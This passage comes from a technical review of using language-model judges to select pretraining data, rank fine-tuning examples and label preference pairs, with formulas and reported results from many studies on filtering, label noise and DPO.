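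The experiment shows that style affects the scores, but it involved no training runs. Rewriting a page might make it better training data. Nemotron-CC, a large corpus, includes 1.9 trillion tokens of machine-written text, mostly rephrased web pages, added for that purpose.

### A filter that works for an unexpected reason

Filters can also raise test scores without selecting what their designers intended. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), first released as "The Data-Quality Illusion", Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues studied classifiers trained to distinguish a trusted collection from ordinary web pages. They trained 350-million-parameter models on the web pages that looked most like the trusted collection, using several collections and cutoffs.

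Stricter selection generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with two of the trusted collections, strict selection produced models that predicted the collection worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages did. They should have predicted it better if the filter worked by finding text like the collection.

The explanation lies in what such a classifier computes. If $p_T(x)$ is the probability of a text in the trusted collection and $p_W(x)$ its probability on the web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

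$$s(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(x) + p_W(x)}.$$

If one kind of text makes up a millionth of the trusted collection and a ten-millionth of the web, it scores 0.91. A second kind that makes up a hundred-thousandth of both scores only 0.5, although it is ten times as common in the trusted collection as the first. The filter therefore favours text that is rarer on the web than in the trusted collection, even if it is rare in both. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided one trusted collection into tenths by score, stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top tenth and made prediction of the bottom tenth much worse. The top tenth also most resembled the test questions.

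They also report that a model trained on filtered data scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for one trained directly on the trusted data. To get enough trusted text, they used the top 20% of web pages under an earlier filter, while the filtered data was the top 1% under a second filter. The comparison is therefore partly between a loose filter and a strict one, which makes the result less surprising.

None of these labels came from a judge, but the same mistake is easy to make with judged quality. If selecting for educational value raises test scores, that may be because it removes spam and badly extracted pages, which almost any sensible criterion would also remove.

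### Why good texts can make a poor training set

A judge assesses one or two texts at a time, so it can miss gaps in the millions of texts a model learns from. A thousand excellent explanations of photosynthesis would each deserve a high score, even though together they cover only one subject. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) show that selecting data too narrowly can weaken a model on other tests. They chose web pages by their similarity to the questions in particular tests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on pages that resembled ARC-Easy scored 81.1 on that test but only 25.7 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. When the pages were chosen to suit ten tests at once, the scores were 79.7 on ARC-Easy and 40.4 on TriviaQA.

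Nait Saada and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they sorted web pages into bands by score and trained a model on each band. Models trained on middle bands predicted the top-scoring 5% of pages better than a model trained on the top-scoring pages did, possibly because those middle bands were more varied.

Repetition is invisible to a judge for the same reason. If texts $A$ and $B$ teach the same thing, their training values don't add up:

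$$V(\{A, B\}) < V(\{A\}) + V(\{B\}).$$

A pairwise judge would still give high scores to both copies of a good document. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, removing repeated text raised the 22-task score from 24.7 to 26.8, nearly as much as their best quality filter added in a separate experiment. But moderate repetition may do little harm, since models trained on their final dataset performed very well even though 85% of its documents were still redundant by a different definition of near-duplicates.

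A judge's fixed score also does not depend on what the model already knows. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a rater whose scores could depend on the model's current state, and found that the mix of sources it rated highly changed during training.

The choice of test can make a criterion look better than it is. When Mizrahi and colleagues selected pages by similarity to the tests, they matched unfiltered training on ARC-Easy, a school science test, with about a tenth of the compute. They still needed more than half the compute on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They suggest that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in certain documents. Educational pages contain a lot of school science, so a developer who tests an educational criterion mainly on school science will overestimate its general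 benefit.

Model size and training budget also affect how strictly to filter, but researchers disagree about how much. Mizrahi and colleagues estimate that the best share of the data to keep rises from 3% at $10^{20}$ operations to 30% at $10^{23}$. The models behind their estimate used at most about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, so the upper figure is an extrapolation. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in the best cutoff once they allowed for noise. Mohri and colleagues found that longer training favours weaker filters, which supports the direction of Mizrahi and colleagues' estimate, but none of these studies gives a share that a developer could safely copy. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Gao in which aggressive filtering made models worse at many tasks because the filter's target represented those tasks poorly.

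### Measuring training value more directly

If judged quality is only a proxy for training value, a developer could try to learn training value directly. DataRater, from Google DeepMind, does this with a small 50-million-parameter rater. The rater gives each text $x_i$ in a batch a score $\phi(x_i)$, and the text's influence on a language model's next update is proportional to $e^{\phi(x_i)}$, as in weighted sampling at temperature 1. After two weighted updates, the method measures the language model's error on held-out text. It then works backwards through the updates to calculate how changing each text's weight would have changed that error, and adjusts the rater to reduce it. Over time, texts that speed up learning get higher scores without anyone having to define quality.

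Calian and colleagues trained raters for three web collections and used them to filter data for models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters. Filtering improved results in 73 of 84 comparisons. On the dirtier collections, it reduced the compute needed to match ordinary training at 1 billion parameters by up to 46.6%. On C4, which was already clean, the gains were small. Low-scoring data included garbled characters, scanning errors, long tables of numbers and text entirely in capitals, so much of the benefit seems to come from removing obvious rubbish.

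Training the rater takes about 58% as much compute as training one 1-billion-parameter model, so even with the largest saving, the method reduces total compute only if the rater is used for at least two such models. The method covers only the next two updates, although Calian and colleagues got similar results with up to eight. Its main limitation is that the held-out text came from the same collection as the training data, so the rater learned what helps a model predict more of that collection. On the Pile, which is over 97% English, the rater gave low scores to text in other languages.

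Mizrahi and colleagues' method, BETR, uses a set of tests in place of the judge's criterion. It takes example questions from the tests and ranks 10 million web documents by their similarity to each question. A document's score is its best rank for any question. A simple classifier then learns to recognise the top 10% and scores the whole corpus. The method requires no training runs and little compute, since the computationally intensive similarity calculations cover less than 0.1% of the documents.

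The method matched the best existing filters with 35% to 55% of their compute on the tests it targeted, but it did worse on other tests. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Selection method | Average over 10 common tests | Average over 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the 10 tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
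| BETR aimed at the 39 tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |

The drop from 46.3 to 44.2 clearly shows the risk of choosing data to suit a short list of tests, even one that covers science, general knowledge and common sense. The problem may be slightly smaller than the drop suggests, because Li and colleagues had chosen the DCLM classifier partly for its results on the suite that the 39 tests came from.

In a side experiment, Mizrahi and colleagues compared classifiers trained on the same labels. A language model with 302 million parameters got 82.4% of held-out labels right, and a simple word-based classifier got 75.4%. Models trained on the data these classifiers selected scored 61.6 and 62.2, respectively. The difference in scores may be due to chance, but the language model's higher accuracy brought no visible benefit.

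Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, get information about training value from models that other people have already trained. They took 90 public models and measured how well each predicted text from tens of thousands of websites. If the models that predict a site well also tend to do well on a chosen set of tests, the site gets a high score. For site $j$ the score is

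$$\gamma_j = \sum_{k \neq l} \operatorname{sign}(y_k - y_l)\,\big(r_{kj} - r_{lj}\big),$$

where $y_k$ is model $k$'s test result and $r_{kj}$ is its rank among the models at predicting text from the site, with higher ranks for better prediction. They take the highest-scoring sites and train a simple classifier on them to score individual pages.

The method requires no new language models, only running existing ones on samples of text. Thrush and colleagues tested it in preregistered experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It beat the DCLM classifier on a lightly filtered pool and roughly equalled it on a heavily filtered one. It still depends on the choice of tests, and scoring whole sites first hides differences between their pages. A correlation may also be misleading, since strong models might predict a site's text well because they are strong, even if the site taught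 them nothing useful.

None of the three methods relies on a judge to define quality, but each requires someone to choose the tests or held-out text that represent it. Developers can also combine the approaches. *MiniCPM4* (2025) includes texts with high judge scores among the candidate examples for its quality classifier, on the hypothesis that texts that improve a trained model also make good examples for a classifier.

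### Designing a trial run

Developers can test judge labels by training small models that differ only in their data. They need to compare the model trained on high-scoring texts with several others, because each comparison rules out a different explanation for its results.

| Data for the comparison model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random texts, same number of tokens | Does selection help at all? |
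| Random texts, with extra tokens worth the cost of the labels | Would more training have been a better use of the money? |
| Low-scoring texts | Do the scores carry information about training value? |
| Texts chosen by scores shuffled within each source and length band | Does the score matter beyond the mix of sources and lengths? |
| Texts chosen by a cheap classifier | Are judge labels worth paying for? |

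Shuffling scores within groups keeps the proportions of, say, encyclopaedia articles and short forum posts the same as in the real selection, whereas shuffling them across the whole corpus would produce another random selection. If a model trained on the version shuffled within groups performs as well as one trained on the real selection, the developer could have set those proportions by hand.

A model trained on low-scoring texts can do badly only because many of those texts are spam, so it is useful to train another model on mid-scoring texts. If that model does as well as one trained on the top-scoring texts, the scores can be used to identify junk but not much else, and a looser cutoff would probably work as well.

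To work out the extra tokens, the developer converts the cost of scoring into training. Using the standard estimates of $2MN$ operations for scoring and $6MN$ for training, scoring $N_{\text{label}}$ tokens with a rater of $M_{\text{label}}$ parameters costs as much as training a model of $M_{\text{train}}$ parameters on

$$\Delta N = \frac{M_{\text{label}}\, N_{\text{label}}}{3\, M_{\text{train}}}$$

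more tokens. The size of the planned model belongs in this formula, not the size of the trial model. Suppose a developer keeps a tenth of the corpus and uses a 1.3-billion-parameter rater. For a planned model of 70 billion parameters, the baseline should get about 6% more data. For a trial model of 1.4 billion parameters, the same formula would give it about four times as much data in total, which would make almost any labels look like a waste. The judge's own queries come on top.

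Every version should run with several random seeds, which change the model's starting weights, the order of the data and any random draws in the selection. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, found that repeated runs of 1-billion-parameter models on the same data could differ with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks. If the standard deviation is $\sigma$ and each version has $n$ seeds, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

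$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of 0.8 points, so a one-point gain could easily be chance. Distinguishing a one-point gain from chance would take about eight seeds for each training set. Scores averaged over many tasks usually vary less than scores on single tasks.

The tests should include some that have little to do with the criterion. If the criterion is educational value, these could be story completion, everyday reasoning, programming and the prediction of informal text. Researchers should fix the list before training and keep a few tests unused until the selection method is final. Results for each task matter as much as the average, because a large gain in science can hide small losses elsewhere.

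### How well small runs predict large ones

Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to test how reliably small training runs can be used to choose data for larger models. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of data, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that looked better at a small size was also better at 1 billion parameters. With models of 150 million parameters, this was true of about 80% of pairs. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to several small sizes was no more efficient than comparing models of one size.

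Eighty percent is useful, but a trial of judge labels would probably do worse. Some of the 25 collections differ widely, such as a corpus filtered without a quality classifier and a strictly filtered one. Two selections from the same pool will usually be more alike, so a small trial is more likely to rank them wrongly.

Some tests are much more useful than others in small trials. Results on ARC-Easy were predictable with a tiny fraction of the final compute, HellaSwag needed far more, and BoolQ was close to useless. Relying on science questions could overstate the value of an educational criterion, since they are the questions most likely to favour it. A better solution is to record the probability that a model gives to the correct answer as well as whether it picks that answer. With such measures, results from small models predicted the better collection more than 80% of the time on several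 tests, including HellaSwag and two programming tests, with 0.01% of the compute.

Li and colleagues compared somewhat larger models. Across ten ways of preparing data, scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 412 million and 0.96 with scores at 1.4 billion. One run takes 26 hours on an H100 GPU at 412 million parameters and 240 hours at 1.4 billion. Running the six versions with three seeds each would therefore take around 470 GPU-hours at the smaller size, about as much as two runs at the larger one. A sensible plan is to run everything at the smaller size, repeat the two or three best versions at the larger one, and try more than one cutoff at both. The trial would still cover only models far smaller than the best current ones, and the ideal cutoff may change with size.

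### When the judge also grades the result

Some developers test a trained model by having a language-model judge compare its answers with a baseline's. If the same judge labelled the training data, the test is circular, because training on the data it selected makes the new model more likely to produce whatever the judge rates highly, including features that don't make an answer better.

Suppose a judge gives undeserved credit for a confident tone, and training on its preferred texts makes the new model's answers sound more confident but no better. If the extra credit is worth 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, the judge will prefer the new model in 62% of comparisons. The developer would conclude from this that the labels work. Repeating the comparisons or swapping the order of the answers would give the same result. A control trained on low-scoring texts would not expose the problem either,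 because its answers would sound less confident and lose.

Using a judge from another developer helps only as far as its biases differ from those of the first judge. Questions with known answers, programs that either run or fail, and prediction of unseen human text are much safer tests because they don't depend on a judge's taste. When a test requires opinions, people should compare at least a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

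## Labelling fine-tuning examples and preference pairs

After pretraining, developers use judges in two ways. In fine-tuning, a judge ranks example answers, and the developer selects or tags them by rank, much as with web pages. In preference training, the developer uses the judge's verdict directly as the label.

### Ranking fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning collections have usually been filtered several times already, and a judge that grades their examples one at a time tends to give most of them similar grades. *Introspective X Training* therefore tried comparing examples in pairs on one such collection, which had 2.2 million long examples.

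The researchers sampled pairs so that each example took part in seven comparisons, which took about 7.7 million queries for a collection of that size. Qwen3-30B-A3B judged each pair once, in random order, and a tie counted as half a win for each side. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry fit to turn the results into scores, then labelled the lowest 10% of examples "low", the next 20% "medium-low", the next 30% "medium", the next 25% "medium-high" and the top 15% "high". They did not tune these cutoffs on test results.

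They report that seven comparisons were enough for a stable ranking, but the individual scores must still be rough. Even if all seven opponents had known scores and were evenly matched with the example, its score would have a standard error of 0.76. If the true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the middle band is 0.78 wide, so many examples will land in a band next to the correct one.

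In fine-tuning, the label goes into the system message, an instruction that precedes the conversation. The model learns to use the label but not to predict it. The table shows average results for a 7.5-billion-parameter model.

| Tests | No labels | Labels from single-text scores | Labels from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (7 tests) | 50.6 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Programming (2 tests) | 37.2 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
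| General (3 tests) | 31.8 | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| All 12 tests | 43.7 | 45.4 | 46.1 |

Pairwise comparisons added 0.7 points to the gain from single-text scores, or closer to 0.6 when calculated from the unrounded averages. Results improved on seven tests and worsened on five. Nearly half of the net gain came from AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics exam, where the 3.4-point rise amounts to about one more correct answer.

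The researchers sampled several answers per question on most tests, which reduces one source of noise, but they report only one training run per setting. Results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. The preference training of an 8-billion-parameter model was repeated with five random seeds, and the model's average score over four tests had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If fine-tuning runs vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and a gain of 0.6 could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 2.4-point gain over no labels.

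A repeatable gain would still not show that comparing examples works better than grading them, because the two prompts used different criteria. The single-text prompt used the same general criteria as in pretraining. The pairwise prompt instructed the judge to choose the example that would better teach a model to reason, and to verify the final answer, penalise long-winded reasoning and favour harder problems. The percentile cutoffs also guarantee that the pairwise labels spread over five bands, whereas most of the grades may have fallen into one or two. A fair test would grade examples on the pairwise criteria, rank them by averaged grades and cut that ranking at the same percentiles.

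*Introspective X Training* offers a hint about whether to drop weak examples instead of labelling them. The researchers continued training on a mathematics corpus, keeping the top one, two or three quality bands and labelling the examples in every version. The model trained on the top band alone got worse after about $10^{21}$ operations, while the others kept improving. The top band is small, and the longest runs repeated it eight times, so lack of variety is a likely cause.

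### Judged quality and measured influence

Developers can also choose fine-tuning examples by measuring their effect on a model. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, start from how much an instruction $x$ helps a model predict the answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)},$$

where PPL is perplexity and a high ratio means that the instruction helps little. They show the model a candidate example, then measure how far this ratio falls on a varied set of related examples. Candidates that lower it most are the most valuable, and the selection skips any that closely resemble one already in the set.

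Han and Huang compared this method with DEITA, which grades each example's complexity and quality using small models trained on a stronger model's grades. Each method selected 10% of a collection. GPT-4.1-mini then compared answers from a model trained on that 10% with answers from a model trained on the whole collection. On one collection with Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate exceeded the loss rate by 21.5 percentage points for measured influence and 7.6 for DEITA. DEITA ranked last of five selection methods in all four combinations of model and collection, though it still beat training on the whole collection.

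The results are less one-sided on tests with known answers. In the same setting, measured influence scored 63.5 on MMLU against DEITA's 62.8, but 39.3 against 40.9 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. DEITA also uses grades, so these results aren't direct evidence about pairwise labels, but they do show that judged quality isn't the obvious choice even for small, curated collections.

Han and Huang's results also cast some doubt on favouring hard examples, as the prompt in *Introspective X Training* does. The top tenth of examples by IFD and the top tenth by influence overlapped by only 10% to 14%, compared with 10% expected by chance. However, a high IFD is not quite what people mean by a hard problem.

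### Verdicts as lessons

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the judge's verdicts as the fine-tuning examples themselves. They collected attempts at 8,556 mathematics problems from three sizes of Qwen3 and formed about 91,000 pairs, some from one model and some from two. In about 13,000 pairs, the smaller model was right and the larger one wrong, which discourages the judge from favouring a stronger model's style.

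A much larger Qwen3 model judged each pair of attempts eight times, with access to the reference answer. Each time, it could call either attempt better, both good or both bad. The researchers kept the 85% of pairs on which at least five judgements agreed. Position bias could also produce such agreement if the attempts appeared in the same order all eight times. The new model then learned to write a short comparison and a verdict, before ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics.

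The final 4-billion-parameter model averaged 55.8 on mathematics, compared with 54.2 without the comparison stage and 50.5 when ordinary preference training on the same number of pairs replaced that stage. The method also scored highest at 8 and 14 billion parameters, though its lead over the best alternative was smaller at 8 billion. The result doesn't mean that preference labels are useless for reasoning, because a written comparison contains far more information than a one-word label.

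### From grades to preference pairs

Most experiments on preference labels use Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains a model directly on pairs, without a separate rater. Let $\pi(A)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to answer $A$, and $\pi_0(A)$ the probability before preference training. DPO calculates

$$d = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right],$$

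where $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If the label favours $A$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the model's own change in log-probability as the score. A reversed label changes the sign of $d$.

The labels often come from grades. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset that Cui and colleagues released in 2023, a judge grades four models' answers to each prompt. The highest-graded answer becomes the preferred one, and one of the other three, chosen at random, becomes the rejected one.

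Melikidze and colleagues build pairs in a similar way from the answers of 30 open models. Their judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, grades each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, in separate queries. They don't use the whole-number grade. They take the average weighted by the judge's probability $p_k$ for each grade $k$,

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k,$$

and then average over the four criteria. If the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, the score is 4.6. At 90% and 10% it is 4.9. Whole-number grades would call both a 5.

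On 60,829 UltraFeedback pairs, whole-number grades tied 14.7% of pairs and weighted grades tied none. But weighted grades agreed with the dataset's labels only slightly more often, on 76.7% of pairs compared with 75.4%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that whole-number grades disagreed with the labels on 9.9% of pairs and weighted grades on 23.3%, so removing the ties mostly added disagreements. A developer with pairs to spare might do better to use whole-number grades and discard the tied pairs. On a separate benchmark of preference judgements, weighted grades scored higher than whole-number grades, 74.4% to 69.8%.

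Letting the judge reason before grading gave worse results. In 88% of pairs, it put nearly all its probability on a single grade for each criterion on each answer, so the ties returned.

In direct pairwise labelling, the judge sees both answers and picks the better one. This takes two queries per pair to cover both orders, whereas grading on the four criteria takes eight. But grading scales better when there are many answers to one prompt, because 30 sets of grades rank all 435 pairs. Grades also show the size of the gap between two answers, which a single verdict does not. Direct comparison avoids most ties but exposes the judge to differences in tone. Melikidze and colleagues didn't train models on direct comparisons, so we can't tell from their results which format gives better labels.

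They found that a rater's accuracy at predicting preferences is a poor guide to how well it labels training data. A reward model, a rater trained on preference pairs, scored higher than their judge on the benchmark of preference judgements, but in early experiments its labels produced significantly worse fine-tuned models. They give no figures, but the finding resembles the one for pretraining filters, where agreement with people did not predict which filter was better.

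### Which pairs are worth labelling

With 30 answers per prompt, a developer has to choose which two to compare. Melikidze and colleagues tested several rules for choosing them on the same prompts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset. The rules that select the likely best and worst answers use a rater that predicts each answer's score and the uncertainty of that prediction, so only two answers per prompt need grades. The gap in the table is the average difference between the grades of the preferred and rejected answers. The gains are in percentage points over the starting model.

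| Pair | Gap | Gain, 4 tests | Gain without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong answers | 0.27 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.51 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Best of four and a random other | 0.94 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Two random answers | 0.96 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 1.63 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Largest plausible gap | 2.59 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| Likely best and likely worst | 2.78 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
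| Best and worst of all 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 5.2 |

The last column matters because AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language-model judge to compare answers, accounted for at least half of the gain in every row with a large gap. Without AlpacaEval 2, the advantage of large gaps is smaller but still clear. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points in the four-test average as noise, so the order of the bottom four rows is only partly reliable.

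Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the large-gap rules gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs. A large gap makes the label more likely to be right and gives the model a clearer contrast to learn from. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Picking the pair with the most uncertain outcome gave one of the smallest gains in the table. Such pairs provide the most information about the two texts' scores under the Bradley–Terry model, but a preference dataset is meant to improve the model trained on it.

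Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a criterion from that purpose. For each pair, let $g$ describe how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change $d$. A set of pairs then has the matrix

$$\Sigma = \text{average of } g g^{\top},$$

which measures how well labels on those pairs would determine each direction of change. A second matrix, $I$, measures how strongly each direction affects the model's output. Under their assumptions, the shortfall of the trained model after $n$ labels is proportional to

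$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\left(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\Sigma^{\dagger}$ is a generalised inverse and tr sums the diagonal. They prove that no training method can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

Suppose a model can change in two equally important ways, by becoming more detailed or more cautious, and each pair tests only one of them. If half the pairs test each, the trace is $1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4$. If 90% test detail, it is $1/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 11.1$, so the developer needs almost three times as many labels for the same result. A good set of pairs therefore covers all the differences that matter instead of repeating one contrast many times.

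The developer can calculate a good selection of pairs to label before buying any labels, using the starting model in place of the unknown ideal one. In a test with Pythia-2.8B, Han and colleagues selected half or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting model's answers more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size. Han and colleagues also report gains with GPT-2-large, using only 175 comparisons.

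Arbitrary selection is a weak baseline, and nobody has compared this criterion with choosing large gaps. The theory also assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with no bias towards length or tone. The method saves most when labels cost much more than answers, as they do with human annotators, but Melikidze and colleagues used a language-model judge, and generating answers took about as much computation as grading them.

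### What wrong labels do

Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose the better answer should win with probability $p$, and a share $e$ of all labels then flips at random. The better answer wins if it should have won and the label stayed the same, or if it should have lost and the label flipped:

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

With $e = 0.15$, a true preference of 88% appears as 77%, and the gap between the answers on the Bradley–Terry scale shrinks from 2 to about 1.2. The observed preference can't exceed 85%, however large the true gap is.

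Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

so the better answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels flip. The developer pays in quantity. For close pairs, getting the same precision takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, which is twice as many at 15% flips and six times as many at 30%.

Errors that depend on a feature of the answers, such as length, can train the model towards worse answers. If the judge overrates long answers, the same 15% of wrong labels might all fall on pairs where the better answer is shorter. If those pairs make up 20% of the data, three quarters of their labels are wrong. For that group $e$ is 0.75, so the factor $1-2e$ is negative and training pushes the model towards the longer, worse answer. An overall accuracy of 85% is therefore not enough to show whether labels are safe to train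 on.

### How much noise training tolerates

Researchers usually test tolerance of wrong labels by flipping some on purpose. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a model trained with DPO beat PaLM 2-L, an older Google model, in 83.0% of comparisons with 10% of labels flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%. It had won 47.7% before preference training, so most of the benefit remained. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which uses a different measure, reports a sharper decline in how often the trained model ranks two answers correctly, from 63.6% with no added flips to 55.2% with 40%. By the formula, 40% flips leave a fifth of the original signal, yet the model kept over a third of its advantage over guessing.

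Dataset size may explain some of this tolerance. If a few thousand good pairs can train a model as well as 60,000 random ones, a large dataset can still contain enough good pairs when many of its labels are wrong.

The baseline in these experiments also contains some wrong labels before any are flipped. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of unmodified UltraFeedback labels. Some of those disagreements must be the reward model's errors. But if 10% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random raises the share of wrong labels to $0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.20 = 26\%$.

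Correcting suspect labels can improve the trained model. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that conflicted with a reward model's judgements, which were 25% of one dataset and 20% of another. Training on the altered datasets improved models more than training on the originals.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) instead estimates a weight for every label during training. Labels that agree with the model keep full weight, labels that conflict with it lose weight, and the method reverses those that conflict strongly. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, the trained model's win rate did not fall, and it remained higher than the win rate of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels.

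No such method can find every wrong label, and Luo and colleagues calculate the limit. Suppose the true gap $d$ between two answers is known, and a label is equally likely to be intact or flipped. The best possible test still misclassifies it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}},$$

where $e$ is here the base of natural logarithms. That is 12% for a gap of 2 and 38% for a gap of 0.5. Finding every flipped label among $n$ pairs takes gaps of about $\log n$, or 11 for 60,000 pairs, and real gaps are rarely anywhere near that large. Several judgements per pair would provide more evidence, provided that their errors differ.

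Automatic correction is also risky when the errors are systematic. If most labels favour long answers, the model learns to favour them too, and then contradicts the labels that correctly favour short answers. Luo and colleagues' guarantee covers label flips that depend on features of the answers, but only if the first round of training already moves the model towards the correct preferences.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) deals with such errors more directly, by estimating the chance that a label was flipped from features of each pair. Its experiments flip up to 40% of labels according to a randomly generated rule based on those features. Luo and colleagues point out that this correction is reliable only if its model of the flips is right, so a developer has to suspect the right feature in advance. The random rule also stands in for a judge's biases, but real biases favour length,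 polish and confidence, which a language model can easily learn to produce.

Training can also keep the judge's uncertainty. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* trains on the strength of each preference instead of just the winner, and its method's win rate was 1.3 to 1.5 points higher than DPO's at each level of noise. A different loss that also used soft labels did about 10 points worse than DPO, so results depend heavily on how training uses the uncertainty.

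### A reliable difference between weak answers

The difference in quality between the two answers in a preference pair may matter more than the quality of the preferred answer, although developers often pay for excellent preferred answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on preference pairs whose answers all came from weaker models. Fine-tuning it to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

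One preference dataset used no judge. For each prompt, it labelled the answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as preferred and the answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected. It was compared with the preference data for Tülu 3, an openly documented model. That data used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of grades from GPT-4o. The same 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 57.2 on 11 tests before training on either dataset, averaged 63.4 after training on the Qwen pairs and 63.0 after training on the Tülu 3 data.

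Labelling by model size is a crude rule, since a smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the same pairs, and its labels matched the rule's on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, about the same as training on the rule's labels.

The direction of the difference did matter. In another experiment, training a model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model raised its score from 63.9 to 64.3, while reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a mathematical model of a simple classifier, in which training moves the student towards one teacher and away from a weaker one. Both teachers make mistakes, but the difference between them points towards the truth on average, and when there are many parameters, their mistakes are mostly unrelated to the student's.

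A difference in quality between two answers is not always enough to improve the student. Training on pairs of answers from Qwen 2.5 72B and its 32B or 14B version made the student worse, perhaps because it lowered the probability of rejected answers that were much better than the student's own. Answers far weaker than the student's own helped less than expected.

Geng and colleagues also found that gains levelled off once the preferred answers were about 0.55 of a grade better on average. Melikidze and colleagues found that gaps above 1.6 gave much better results than gaps just under 1, but the two measures are not comparable. Geng and colleagues averaged the difference between two models over all prompts, including those where the smaller model did better. Melikidze and colleagues mostly subtracted the lower grade from the higher, which gives a positive gap even when two models are equally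 good.

Pairing models by size also makes the training pairs less varied. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, labelling Qwen3-32B's responses as better than Qwen3-0.6B's gave the largest gain across four tests with DPO, but did much worse with two other training methods. A reward model trained on those pairs improved by 10 points on its benchmark, compared with 28 points for one trained on random pairs. Geng and colleagues got good results with SimPO, one of those two methods, so the weakness may depend on the models and prompts.

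Preference training can also amplify a consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers far beyond anything in the data. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers with three bold section headings to answers with two. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer, already more than either. Afterwards it averaged 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. A judge that consistently favours an irrelevant feature creates the same kind of difference in the pairs it labels.

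## Effects on the alignment of the trained model

In most training experiments, "alignment" means that a model is harmless and honest, follows instructions, and doesn't flatter its users. Researchers can measure all four properties, and developers rely on preference training to produce them. The most direct evidence on judge labels comes from studies in which researchers train a model on a judge's pairwise verdicts and then ask people to assess its behaviour.

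### A judge in place of human labellers

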